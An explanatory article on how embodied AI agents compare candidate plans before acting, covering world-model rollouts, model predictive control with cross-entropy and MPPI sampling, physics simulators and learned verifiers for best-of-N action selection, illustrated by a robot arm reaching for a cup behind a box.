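# Testing candidate plans against environmental feedback in embodied AI agents, and what outcomes can and cannot confirm

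## What it means to test a plan before committing to it

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a body, which may be physical, like a robot arm, or simulated, like a character in a virtual kitchen. It can usually reach its goal in more than one way, and it can compare the options before it moves. Research on how to do this draws on robotics, planning (the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

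Testing a plan before committing to it matters because physical actions are hard to undo. A program that repairs software can run a draft, read the error message and restore the old file. A robot that knocks a cup off a table may be unable to undo the damage. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that trials are easy to run and reverse in software, while recovery becomes difficult in the physical world. An agent commits to a plan when it executes an action whose effects it may be unable to undo. Testing the plan first means collecting evidence about it while the alternatives are still open.

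### A cup behind a box

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup, and a box is in the way. The arm can reach over the box, reach around it, or move it first.

The *state* is the full condition of this small world, including where the cup, the box and the arm are, how heavy the box is, and whether there is coffee in the cup. An *observation* is what the sensors return at one moment, here a camera image in which the box covers most of the cup, plus the angles of the arm's joints. An *action* is one command to the body, such as "raise the gripper five centimetres". A *policy* is the rule or network that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. A *plan* is a sequence of actions laid out in advance. Each of the arm's options is a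 *candidate plan*, one of several sequences the agent compares before committing to one.

A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Say the arm receives 1 when it takes hold of the cup and 0 at every other step. What the agent tries to maximise is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting a little less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this sum, the return, as

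G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Now some invented numbers for the arm. Reaching over the box takes 15 steps and works six times in ten; moving the box first takes 17 steps and works nine times in ten. The expected returns are 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.52 and 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.76, so the slower plan wins easily. The discount hardly mattered. The two success rates decided it, and the arm does not know them. Testing a plan is mostly a way of estimating such numbers without paying full price for them.

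One tool for this is a *world model*, a learned or programmed model that predicts what follows from an action. A *rollout* is one run of a plan or policy from a starting state, either in a world model or in the real environment. It matters which one is meant, because a real rollout could break a cup, while a rollout in a model just uses some computation.

### What the camera cannot see

The arm's camera captures only part of the state. This is called partial observability, and Murphy describes the standard formal model of it, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, each action changes the hidden state of the world, partly at random, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on the new state and on sensor noise. Different states can produce the same image. The front of the box looks the same whether the cup behind it is touching the box or a hand's width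 away, but the arm needs to reach differently in each case.

A policy that responds only to the current image will do worse than one that also uses the past. Ideally, the agent would track a *belief state*, a probability distribution over possible states given everything it has seen and done. Murphy calls computing this exactly "wildly intractable", so robots approximate it.

*Imagine-TAMP* (Singha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses one such approximation for a robot that looks for a soup can on a crowded shelf. The program keeps a set of weighted guesses about where the can is. When the camera fails to find the can, the program multiplies the weight of each guess by 1 − p × v, where p is the chance of detecting a visible can and v is how visible the can would have been at that spot. The same rule works for the cup. If half the weight is on "behind the box" and half on "at the left edge of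 the table", with p = 0.9 and visibilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a failed look changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455 and 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095. These rescale to 83% and 17%, so the failed look raises the probability that the cup is behind the box from 50% to 83%.

Looking again does not always help. *TAMPAgent* (2026) describes a run in which a robot had to put an apple in a bowl, but a toy penguin hid most of the apple from every viewpoint the robot could reach. The agent adopted the working hypothesis that the apple was behind the penguin and drafted the whole plan, but it settled the details of only the first action, which was to pick up the penguin. Sometimes the arm itself blocks the view. To handle this, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trains a teacher policy on the complete state, then trains the policy the robot will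 actually use to imitate the teacher from partial observations.

The cup problem is a choice between looking again and moving something, and Singha and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. They simulated 50 shelf scenes with 9 to 15 objects in the way. A planner that preferred the plan with the fewest actions kept looking without moving any objects, and found the target in 46% of the scenes. A planner that estimated how much arm movement each plan would need, and how well it would expose the target, succeeded in 84%. The improvement came from moving objects at all, since a version of the second planner that didn't forecast what the camera would see also reached 84%. The forecast only reduced the number of objects removed per scene, from 2.46 to 2.12. On an open tabletop, where the camera had many more angles to choose from, the first planner already succeeded in 96% of scenes.

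### Learning with and without a model

An agent that acts repeatedly can learn from what happens, and reinforcement learning offers two broad ways to do it.

*Model-free* reinforcement learning learns how much reward an action tends to bring without learning what the action does. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent stores an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state, and after each attempt it moves that estimate toward the return it received. If the stored value for reaching over the box is 0.5, the attempt fails with a return of 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. The update lowers the estimate but doesn't record why the attempt failed, which might have been because the agent's elbow clipped the box.

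*Model-based* reinforcement learning first learns a world model, then uses it to plan or to train a policy. The same failed attempt becomes a record of state, action, reward and next state, which corrects the model's estimate of the box's size, which was too small. The correction also changes the model's forecast for reaching around the box, which the arm never tried. The usual reason for the extra work, which Murphy gives, is that methods without a model may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, and this is a problem when real interactions are expensive.

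In practice, the agent acts, records the result, updates its model and plans again, and the new plan determines what data it collects next. It acts partly to reduce *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. An arm that has never pushed a box like this one could learn a lot from a gentle push, but the push has to stay within a safety limit. Staying within such limits during learning as well as after it is the problem of *safe exploration*.

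The same cycle can run inside a single task. In *receding-horizon execution*, the agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, then plans again from the new observation. *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) works roughly this way on cluttered shelves. A language model proposes which objects to shift and in which direction, a learned world model predicts the results two actions ahead, and the system executes the first action of the best branch, then searches again. It succeeded in 80.8% of simulated tasks. Cutting the lookahead to a single action reduced success to 70.6%.

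In those simulated trials, however, the cameras captured the shelf only at the start. After each action, the model's own prediction served as the next state, with no new observation to check it against. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials.

### Three ways to check a candidate

Before the arm moves, it could pass the camera image and a proposed reach to a *verifier*, a model that gives a candidate a score, such as 0.7, before execution. A verifier can learn from past examples which proposals tend to end well, without working out what would happen along the way. The arm could also run each candidate through a world model, step by step, and check where the cup, the box and its own elbow end up.

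Or the agent could try reaching over the box, perhaps slowly, and see what happens. *Environmental feedback* is what the agent observes after acting, including rewards, errors and changes in the scene. An *outcome judge* then decides whether the attempt worked. The judge may be a sensor rule (such as checking whether the gripper's fingers stopped before they closed completely), a model or a person. Terms vary between papers. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "verify" only for judging after the fact and classifies prediction before commitment under "anticipate".

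| Way of checking | Cost | Speed | Risk | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a verifier | Training data in advance, little per candidate | Usually fastest | None during the check | The candidate resembles ones that ended well in the training data |
| Simulate in a world model | Building the model, then computation for every step | Slower with more candidates and longer plans | None during the check | The plan works if the starting state and the predictions are right |
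| Try in the environment | Robot time, wear, putting the scene back | As slow as the movement itself | Damage, or a scene the agent cannot restore | The plan worked this once, according to the outcome judge |

Only the trial provides new facts about this particular box, and those facts are narrow. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can observe the outcomes of the actions it executed, but judging the alternatives requires branching simulations, replays or paired trials. Once the arm has shoved the box aside, the agent cannot find out whether reaching over it would have worked unless someone puts everything back as it was.

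The judge may also check less than the task requires. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out, in its discussion of software, that passing the available tests supports a candidate but doesn't establish that it meets the full specification. Similarly, a gripper sensor can correctly detect that the cup is in hand even though the coffee has spilled.

A robot can combine these methods. Singha and colleagues built one that ranks rough plans in an imagined version of the scene, using estimates that take little computation. It does the more demanding motion planning only for the top-ranked plan, then executes that plan and updates its beliefs from what the camera finds.

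### Sutton's verification principle

Verifiers and world models are also knowledge, and someone has to keep them correct. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Richard Sutton (2001) proposed that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He reasoned that as long as people have to find and repair its errors, the system will stay brittle and can never grow beyond what those people can understand.

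His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many early chess programs relied on hand-written rules about which moves suit which positions, and they became unreliable as the rules accumulated and interfered with one another. Deep Blue didn't need such rules because it searched through the possible continuations, and the search tree justified its choice by showing that the move led to a good position.

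Search verifies the choice of move, but Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game. Where its search stopped, it relied on a scoring function that people had tuned, and it had no way to assess that function. If the function overrated a certain kind of position, the search would find the best route to an overrated position. Sutton cites an exception, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which assessed and improved its own scoring function.

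The predicted effects of actions also usually go unchecked. This does no harm in chess, where a programmer can enter the consequences of every legal move exactly. It does harm outside games, where a programmer can't know exactly, for example, whether a colleague will be in her office or how long the drive to work will take. In 2001, planners almost always relied on people to enter such predictions correctly by hand. For the robot arm, the prediction that "a push moves the box ten centimetres to the left" is false if the box is full of books.

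Sutton (2001) had made the same complaint about perception in a note written the day before. A robot labels something a doorway, fails to get through it, and goes on labelling doorways as before, because nothing connects the failure to the label. Sutton's remedy is to attach a test to the knowledge. A robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can correct its own recogniser of things to sit on. He admits that this is a lot of work, because spelling out how to check even a short statement, such as that there is a book on the table, takes a great deal of detail about sight and touch.

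Learned world models have since replaced some of the hand-entered predictions, but SCOUT's failures are still largely the kind Sutton pointed to. Raj and Xiao report that 7.6% of all simulated runs failed because the system misjudged the hidden part of the scene, 5.2% because the world model mispredicted the effect of an action, and 4.8% for geometric reasons, such as when no available move could open a path. Only 1.6% failed because the search selected badly.

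Still, the principle is argued from examples, and large language models count against its strongest form. They hold a vast amount of knowledge from human text that they never tested by acting. A robot can use such knowledge if it treats it as a guess that later observations can correct. Singha and colleagues asked several vision-language models which of three clusters of objects hid a target. The weakest model picked the right cluster in 53% of 30 scenes, and the search found the target 83% of the time both with and without its advice. A wrong guess delays the search but never rules out the true location. With the best model, which was right every time, the search always succeeded. Sutton, by contrast, has since gone further and proposed training agents on rewards grounded in their own experience.

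It is hard to say how well current agents check their own knowledge, because hardly anyone measures it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 benchmarks for computer-using and robotic systems and counted 55 that explicitly test how well the system acts, 5 that score its predictions, and 3 that score its own judgement of whether it succeeded.

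## Simulating candidate plans in a world model

A world model lets a robot arm test its possible routes to a cup without touching anything. Control engineers worked out the standard procedure for this, *model predictive control*, decades before anyone trained a neural network to predict camera images. The procedure has hardly changed since, and newer systems differ mainly in the components that propose plans and predict their results.

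### The planning loop

The arm repeats five steps:

1. Propose a batch of action sequences, all of the same length. That length is the *horizon*.
2. Run each sequence through the world model from the current state, to predict where it leads.
3. Score each predicted result.
4. Execute only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the new state and start again.

Control engineers usually score with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Write F for the world model, so that the next state is xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ) when the robot takes action uₜ in state xₜ. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, define the cost of a sequence of T actions as

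S = c(x₀) + c(x₁) + … + c(x_T₋₁) + φ(x_T)

and add a further charge for large commands. For the arm, c might charge 100 for any state in which the elbow touches the box, while φ might be the final distance between the gripper and the cup. The planner looks for the sequence whose expected cost is lowest.

Steps 4 and 5 are receding-horizon execution. The arm may plan ten actions but execute only the first, because only that one starts from a state the arm has observed. Each later action starts from a predicted state, and by the tenth action that state depends on nine successive predictions. Williams and colleagues reuse the nine discarded actions by shifting them forward one step and starting the next search from them.

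Searching for a good plan is the hard part because there are too many possible plans to simulate them all. For an arm whose actions each consist of seven numbers, a ten-step plan has 70 numbers, and trying every combination of just three values for each would take 3⁷⁰ rollouts in the model. Planners therefore simulate only a sample of plans. The two most widely used sampling methods differ mainly in how they use the plans' scores.

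### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the *cross-entropy method* in the late 1990s as a general way to optimise. Applied to planning, it keeps a mean and a variance for each action in the plan. It draws candidates from the corresponding bell curves, simulates them, and keeps the best few, which it calls the *elites*. Then it moves the bell curves toward the elites and draws again. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) gives the update in this form:

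μ ← (1 − l)μ + lμ̃

σ² ← (1 − l)σ² + lσ̃²

Here μ̃ and σ̃² are the mean and variance of the elites, and the learning rate l, between 0 and 1, sets how much one batch changes the planner's sampling distribution.

Suppose the arm has settled on pushing the box aside and only has to choose how far. In its world model, a push of 8 cm clears the way exactly, and any other push costs the square of the error. A push of more than 10 cm drops the box off the table, which costs 100. The planner doesn't know these rules and gets only the costs that come out of the rollouts. It starts with a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, and draws six candidates:

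| Push (cm) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 49 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The three elites are 5, 7 and 9 cm, with a mean of 7 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. At l = 1, the planner draws the next batch from a bell curve centred on 7 cm with a standard deviation of 1.6 cm. At l = 0.5, it moves only halfway to these values, giving a mean of 6 cm and a variance of 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 2.67 = 9.3, or a standard deviation of 3.1 cm. After several rounds, it uses the final mean as its plan.

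Averaging the elite plans can produce a bad plan. If half of them pass the box on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. One remedy is to sample from a mixture of several bell curves.

*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) raises a different objection, that random sampling ignores the world model's gradients. When the model is a neural network, these gradients indicate which way to change each action. The objection is fair for long plans with many numbers in them. But gradients help little when the penalty jumps from 4 to 100 at the edge of a table, and sampling handles such jumps without trouble.

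### Path-integral weighting

*Model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, uses every candidate and gives the cheap ones more weight. It starts from a current plan u and makes candidate k by adding random changes εₜᵏ to the actions. After simulating all of them, it computes

wₖ = exp(−Sₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Sⱼ/λ)

uₜ ← uₜ + Σₖ wₖεₜᵏ

so the new plan is a weighted average of the candidates. (*Sampling at Scale* (2026) writes the same rule with α in place of 1/λ.)

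With λ = 10, the same six pushes get different weights: 0.39 each for the pushes of 7 and 9 cm, 0.18 for 5 cm, 0.04 for 3 cm, and almost zero for the other two. The new plan is a push of 7.3 cm. At λ = 1, only the two best candidates count, and the plan becomes 8.0 cm. At λ = 1000, it is 6.1 cm, close to the plain average of all six, including the push that drops the box.

The exponential has a justification. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, prove that for a given set of candidates these weights are the only ones that minimise

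Σₖ wₖSₖ + λ · KL(w‖u)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights depart from equal weights u. Putting all the weight on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost would minimize the first term but make the second large. A higher λ penalizes this departure more, so the weights depend less on the predicted costs. This is a reason to set λ high when the predictions are doubtful.

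The cross-entropy method, by contrast, gives the 5 cm and 7 cm pushes equal weight, although the 5 cm push has nine times the cost. Williams and colleagues also see a problem with the method's shrinking variance, because a good plan for a moving vehicle can become catastrophic within a few time steps, and a planner that has narrowed its search to that plan has few alternatives left. They found no satisfactory rule for widening the search again, so they held the variance constant. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) likewise describes MPPI as carrying over only the mean and resetting the variance at every step.

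Williams and colleagues tested their controller on a one-fifth-scale car, driven around a dirt track at the limits of its grip. The tests covered more than 1,700 laps. They fitted the controller's world model to 30 minutes of human driving. Simulating 1,200 candidate plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million model steps per second. A graphics processor on the car handled loads of this kind.

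### Planning with learned models

The car's model tracked seven quantities, such as position, heading and speed. A robot that works from a camera has to predict far more. Chua and colleagues (2018) and Hafner and colleagues (2019) ran the cross-entropy method through learned neural networks. Hafner's system, PlaNet, planned from images but predicted in a *latent space*, a compressed numerical description of the image, so it didn't have to generate future images pixel by pixel. According to *EV-WM* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026), the later Dreamer agents used the model to train a policy instead of planning at decision time.

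Those systems are no longer current, but PlaNet's approach has returned at a larger scale. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a planner that receives its goal as a photograph. A network turns the photograph into numerical features, and the planner scores each plan by the distance between those features and the ones the world model predicts for the end of the plan. It uses the cross-entropy method to search for the plan with the smallest distance.

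The action part of this model learned from less than 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories not shown in the video, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A vision-language-action model fine-tuned on data from the same source succeeded in 15% and 10%. To help the planner, the researchers gave it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

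Predicting features also saves time. The planner took 16 seconds to choose an action, compared with four minutes when it used Cosmos, a model that generates video, even with a tenth as many candidates in each round. At that speed, a single pick-and-place would take over an hour.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) scaled this design up to 8 billion parameters and trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot. As training computation increased, prediction error fell along a regular curve and planning success rose. Models with at least 2 billion parameters also kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

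Scoring plans by how closely their predicted outcomes match a goal photograph can fail, though, because some plans have to move away from the goal before they can approach it. If the photograph shows the cup in the gripper and the box in its original place, pushing the box aside makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner with a short horizon will avoid it. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested an arm on such problems, including a drawer that could not open until the arm had moved a cup out of the way. The V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials across six tasks. Another planner added a model that learns from practice on the robot which intermediate goals the arm can reach. It succeeded in 26 trials before that practice and 64 after it.

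### Language models propose, video models predict

Random changes to joint movements will almost never produce a plan like "open the drawer, then take out the cube". A language model can write one immediately because its training text covers drawers. Many recent planners therefore keep the loop of model predictive control but use a language model or a vision-language model to propose the candidates. Some combine language with older sampling methods. *LaLa-World* (2026), for example, still samples its candidates with the cross-entropy method, but puts each one into words before passing it to the world model.

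In October 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *World-in-World* (2025), compared a range of image and video generators as world models within a single loop of this kind. They call its stages proposal, simulation and revision. A proposal policy, usually a vision-language model, draws M candidate plans from the current observation o and the goal g. A translation layer turns each plan Aₘ into whatever input the generator accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions. The generator produces the images Oₘ that the agent should see if it follows the plan. In the simplest version, a revision policy then scores every pair and picks

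m* = argmaxₘ S(Aₘ, Oₘ | o, g)

The agent acts on the chosen plan, observes the result and goes round again. The revision policy can also combine several candidates into a new plan, or return an answer to a question in place of an action. Earlier tests had mostly rated how good the generated video looked. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the agent succeeded, on four types of task:

| Task | Size of test | Vision-language model alone | Best result with a world model |
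|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle | 551 episodes | 50.27% | 64.79% |
| Find the spot from which someone took a given photograph | 144 episodes | 35.42% | 46.53% |
| Explore a building, then answer a question about it | 184 questions | 45.7 (answer score) | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 200 episodes | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The first task, *active recognition*, improved most, and the agent needed an average of 4.06 steps instead of 6.24. Only part of this gain came from choosing better plans, because the agent could also use the generated views as extra evidence when it named the object.

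With the robot arm, the improvement was four episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance, and most of the generators gave no improvement without extra training. A weaker starting policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only brought it level with the vision-language model working alone. Zhang and colleagues think contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint, and the results fit that.

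Their best-known finding is that success rose with a generator's *controllability*, meaning how closely the predicted view matched the view the agent really got after the same action, while high visual quality did not reliably bring success. They rated visual quality using two networks trained to match human taste. Fine-tuning generators on recorded pairs of actions and observations also helped, raising one of them, Wan2.1, from 58.26% to 62.61% on active recognition. Another fine-tuned generator improved from 53.36% to 60.98% as the average number of simulations per episode rose from 3 to 11.

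This is a correlation across a fairly small set of generators, and Runway Gen4 is an exception. It had the top score in active recognition, though it is a commercial generator that accepts only text prompts and was not fine-tuned on actions. The finding still makes sense, because a generator that shows the same attractive kitchen whether the agent turns left or right cannot help the agent choose. In the RoboJEPA results, more accurate predictions for given actions also went together with success in planning.

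### Branching and pruning in ParallelWorld

World-in-World compares complete plans side by side. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelWorld*, published in August, grow a tree of possible futures and cut it back as they go. For a manipulation task, one decision works like this:

1. A planner, which is a language-model agent, looks at the current image and proposes one or more next actions, such as grasping a particular bowl. It decides for itself how many are worth comparing.
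2. An image generator draws the scene as it should look after each action.
3. A verifier compares the drawings with the task, discards the unpromising ones and names the branch it currently prefers.
4. The planner either stops or proposes further actions that start from the surviving drawings.
5. When the planner stops, the robot executes the first action of the preferred branch, takes a new image and starts a new tree.

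The verifier here judges imagined outcomes, not the proposed actions themselves.

The main test was LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar robot tasks by changing the instruction or swapping the positions of objects. Most vision-language-action models fail under these changes. Of the seven listed in the paper, the best result in any setting was 38%, and most scores were at or near zero. Harness VLA, the system ParallelWorld builds on, is a more informative comparison because it uses the same kind of planner but executes each action without first simulating the result.

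Success rates were higher with ParallelWorld in all eight settings, each tested over 100 episodes. In the setting that swaps positions in tasks about spatial relations, success rose from 56% to 83%. In tasks that depend on picking the right object, with changed instructions, it rose from 79% to 94%. Over all 800 episodes, successes rose from 489 to 564. The gains were small on tasks with longer sequences or moving parts such as drawers, and in one of those settings success rose only from 29% to 30%.

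Chen, Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of candidates on three of the spatial tasks, with ten episodes of each:

| Candidates per step | Successes in 30 episodes | Success rate | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 7 | 23.3% | 417 seconds |
| Always two | 3 | 10.0% | 2,930 seconds |
| Always four | 11 | 36.7% | 4,890 seconds |
| Planner decides | 22 | 73.3% | 2,402 seconds |

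The adaptive version took nearly six times as long as direct execution, about 40 minutes instead of 7. But it was faster than either fixed version because it didn't compare options when the next move was obvious.

Oddly, always comparing two candidates did worse than comparing none, with 3 successes in 30 against 7. The paper's explanation is that a small fixed number of candidates can leave out the one that matters, while a large number adds pointless alternatives and makes the choice harder. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, and the gap between 3 and 7 could be luck. The gap between 11 and 22 is less likely to be luck. However, direct execution did unusually badly on these tasks, succeeding 23.3% of the time against 56% over all ten tasks in the same setting, so the results probably overstate the benefit of search.

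ParallelWorld also answers questions about simulated scenes, such as whether something changed while the agent was not looking. For these questions, it saves the simulator's state, tries an action, observes the result, and restores the saved state before trying the next action. It doesn't use an image generator here because accurately drawing what lies behind a cupboard, for example, would require the information the agent is trying to find.

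An agent that could rewind the world it was exploring reached 89.86% accuracy on questions about unobserved changes, compared with 70.95% for an agent that explored the same scenes one action at a time. Rewinding gives the agent a perfect world model, which no physical robot has, so these scores are better read as an upper limit on what foresight could add. Even with this ability, accuracy on questions about rigid containers fell from 60% to 50%. According to the paper, the agent could have all the views it needed and still misjudge distances between objects.

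In manipulation tasks, the failures tended to involve contact. An image generator can produce an image of a gripper closed around a handle when the real gripper would slip off, and a verifier that checks only that image will approve it.

### What the comparison itself contributes

Systems like these usually introduce several improvements at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from comparing simulated futures. Lu and colleagues measured that contribution in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Their agent proposes up to eight actions, predicts the immediate result of each, and assigns each result a cost from 0 to 100 based on progress and risk. It then computes the MPPI weights from these costs with λ = 10. A language model makes the final choice after seeing the weights, and it picks the top-weighted candidate about four times in five.

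With one of the language models Lu and colleagues tried, their agent solved 65.7% of 134 tasks in a single attempt. An agent that reasoned and acted one step at a time, without simulation, solved 20.1%. Lu and colleagues' agent still solved 60.4% when it considered only one candidate per step, so comparing eight candidates added about seven tasks. Most of the advantage came from elsewhere in the system, which also predicts each result before acting and remembers past experience. The full system took 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for the simple agent.

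Their analysis helps to explain why more candidates don't automatically help. It bounds how much worse the chosen action can be, on average, than any other action the agent might have taken:

expected excess cost ≤ selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N

The selection gap is the loss (or gain) when the language model departs from the weights. The coverage gap is the loss when the better action is not among the candidates. The term ε is the largest error in the predicted costs, and N is the number of candidates. Extra candidates can shrink the coverage gap but do not reduce ε. With λ = 10 and eight candidates, the last term alone is about 21 points on a 100-point scale, so the bound is loose and is useful mainly as a list of the sources of a planner's loss.

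A single prediction per candidate may also be too few when the agent cannot see the whole scene. In *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a world model turns the camera image into a list of objects and their states, then samples several possible futures for each action. A language model revises its proposal using all of them. For the arm, the cup might touch the box in one future but not in another.

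### Scoring events instead of pictures

Most of these planners score a future by how it looks. EV-WM, the system that Wang and colleagues built, scores it by what has happened in it. After the world model predicts the features of a future scene, a second network translates them into *events*, such as "the drawer is open", "the object has moved" or "the bottle is on the rack". A verifier then combines four numbers:

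S = 1.0 × task progress + 0.5 × consistency with the task's rules + 0.25 × physical plausibility − 0.1 × uncertainty

The planner multiplies the usual distance to the goal by its own weight, subtracts this score, and uses the cross-entropy method to search for the plan with the lowest total. For the cup behind the box, scoring an event such as "the path is clear" would reward pushing the box aside, which comparing photographs might penalise.

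The success rate depends on how the two parts are weighted. In a simple maze with random targets, planning by distance alone succeeded 90% of the time. Adding the event score raised this to 94% when distance had a weight of 10, but lowered it to 84% when distance had a weight of 1.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks, replaying a recorded human demonstration succeeded in 87 of 100 runs. The planner usually scored its own action sequences above the demonstrations, but executing them directly succeeded in only 75 runs. A search over many candidates tends to find those that the model scores too highly. Wang and colleagues got the best result, 88 successes, by keeping the demonstration unless the planner's alternative scored clearly higher. They trained the event network on labels from the simulator's internal state, which are not available in a real kitchen.

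### When a physics simulator replaces the learned model

If learned models get contact wrong, one alternative is a physics simulator, which computes contact from the laws of mechanics. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test plans for a real robot arm at a table. The system builds a three-dimensional copy of the scene in the simulator from a colour image with depth measurements. For objects with moving parts, it needs a second image that shows them in a different position, such as a drawer open instead of closed.

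A vision-language model then proposes several complete plans, and the system combines them into a tree, merging any first steps they share. The simulator executes each action, and the vision-language model compares the scene before and after. It rejects actions that fail or do damage the robot cannot repair, such as knocking a ball off the table. After a rejection, it infers the cause of the problem from the simulated images and adds a corrected plan to the tree, perhaps one that moves the ball first.

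The arm succeeded in 88.8% of 80 real trials, but in only 35.0% without the step that corrects failed plans. When Xu and colleagues replaced the simulator with a commercial video generator, success fell to 21.3%, even though the generator started from a new real photograph before every action, so errors could not build up. In one task, an apple blocked the pen holder. The simulator correctly showed the pen slipping off the apple, while the generated video showed the pen going into the holder.

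The same experiments also illustrate why an agent should test plans before it acts. Xu and colleagues gave a rival system ideal hindsight by having a person supply a correct recovery plan, if one existed, whenever an action failed. Its success rate averaged 66.3%. It did as well as the system that simulated plans first on several tasks where the arm could try again. But another task was to put a holder on a drawer and an apple in the holder. If the arm put the apple in first, it could no longer grip the holder or get the apple out. The system with hindsight succeeded in 5 of 10 trials of this task, while the one that simulated first succeeded in 9.

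A simulator suits tasks with solid objects whose shapes the camera can capture, where success depends on clearance, balance or the order of the steps. It is less useful when something important is out of sight, since a copy built from a camera image contains only what the camera recorded or the software filled in. These tests also covered only five skills, such as picking up, putting down and opening. Searching the tree also takes much more computation as plans get longer, because the number of branches grows exponentially, although running branches in parallel halved the time on the longest task.

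The simulator caused only one of the nine failed trials, by predicting that a pen would come to rest against the gripper when in reality it would have tipped the holder over. Four others failed because of the physical movement itself, such as when the gripper bumped a drawer shut, and four because faulty depth measurements sent the gripper to the wrong place.

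## Scoring candidate actions with a learned verifier

A robot that has to choose its next movement every second or so cannot wait for a world model to generate possible futures. A learned verifier is faster because it scores each candidate action directly, without predicting what would follow.

Such a verifier is usually used for *best-of-N selection*. Most vision-language-action models choose their output partly at random, so running one N times on the same image gives a range of candidate actions. The verifier scores all N, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one, then takes a new image and repeats the process. In many recent systems, each candidate is an *action chunk*, a short series of movement commands that the robot carries out before taking another image. Much of the method's appeal is that the model doesn't need retraining, which would require demonstrations that are expensive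 to collect.

### Coverage and selection

Best-of-N has to generate at least one good candidate and then find it, and it can fail at either step. The chance that at least one candidate is good is called *coverage*, and finding it is called *selection*.

Suppose each reach that a robot arm samples has a 0.3 chance of being right, independently of the others. Five samples then include at least one right reach with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, and ten with probability 0.97. These figures are upper limits on the success rate, because the verifier must still select a right reach from the samples.

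Now add a verifier that passes 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, and let the arm pick at random among those that pass. Of all the samples, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 are right and pass, while 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 are wrong and pass. The arm's pick is therefore right 0.24/0.38 = 63% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the list of passed actions gets longer but contains the same proportion of mistakes. (With only five samples the figure is nearer 58%, since sometimes nothing passes and the arm has to pick a reject.)

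A better verifier helps, but rejecting more wrong actions helps more than passing more right ones, because wrong actions outnumber right ones here. If the verifier passed every right action but still passed 20% of the wrong ones, the arm would be right 68% of the time. If it still passed 80% of right actions but only 10% of wrong ones, the arm would be right 77% of the time.

Real verifiers give graded scores. Choosing the action with the highest score can work better than choosing at random among those that pass, but the highest of many noisy scores is likely to overestimate how good that action is. In practice, the sampled actions also aren't independent. If a policy has mistaken the box for the cup, it will probably make the same mistake in all five samples.

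In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured coverage and selection separately in a simulated kitchen. For each of 48 states, they reset the simulator to that state before executing each of 16 candidates, and had the same policy finish the task every time. A random pick succeeded 68.9% of the time and the best available pick 79.2%. These figures imply that every candidate led to success at 32 states and none did at 10. The choice mattered at only the other 6, where about 3 of the 16 candidates worked on average. All 48 states came from early in runs on four tasks, so the share of states where the choice matters may well differ elsewhere.

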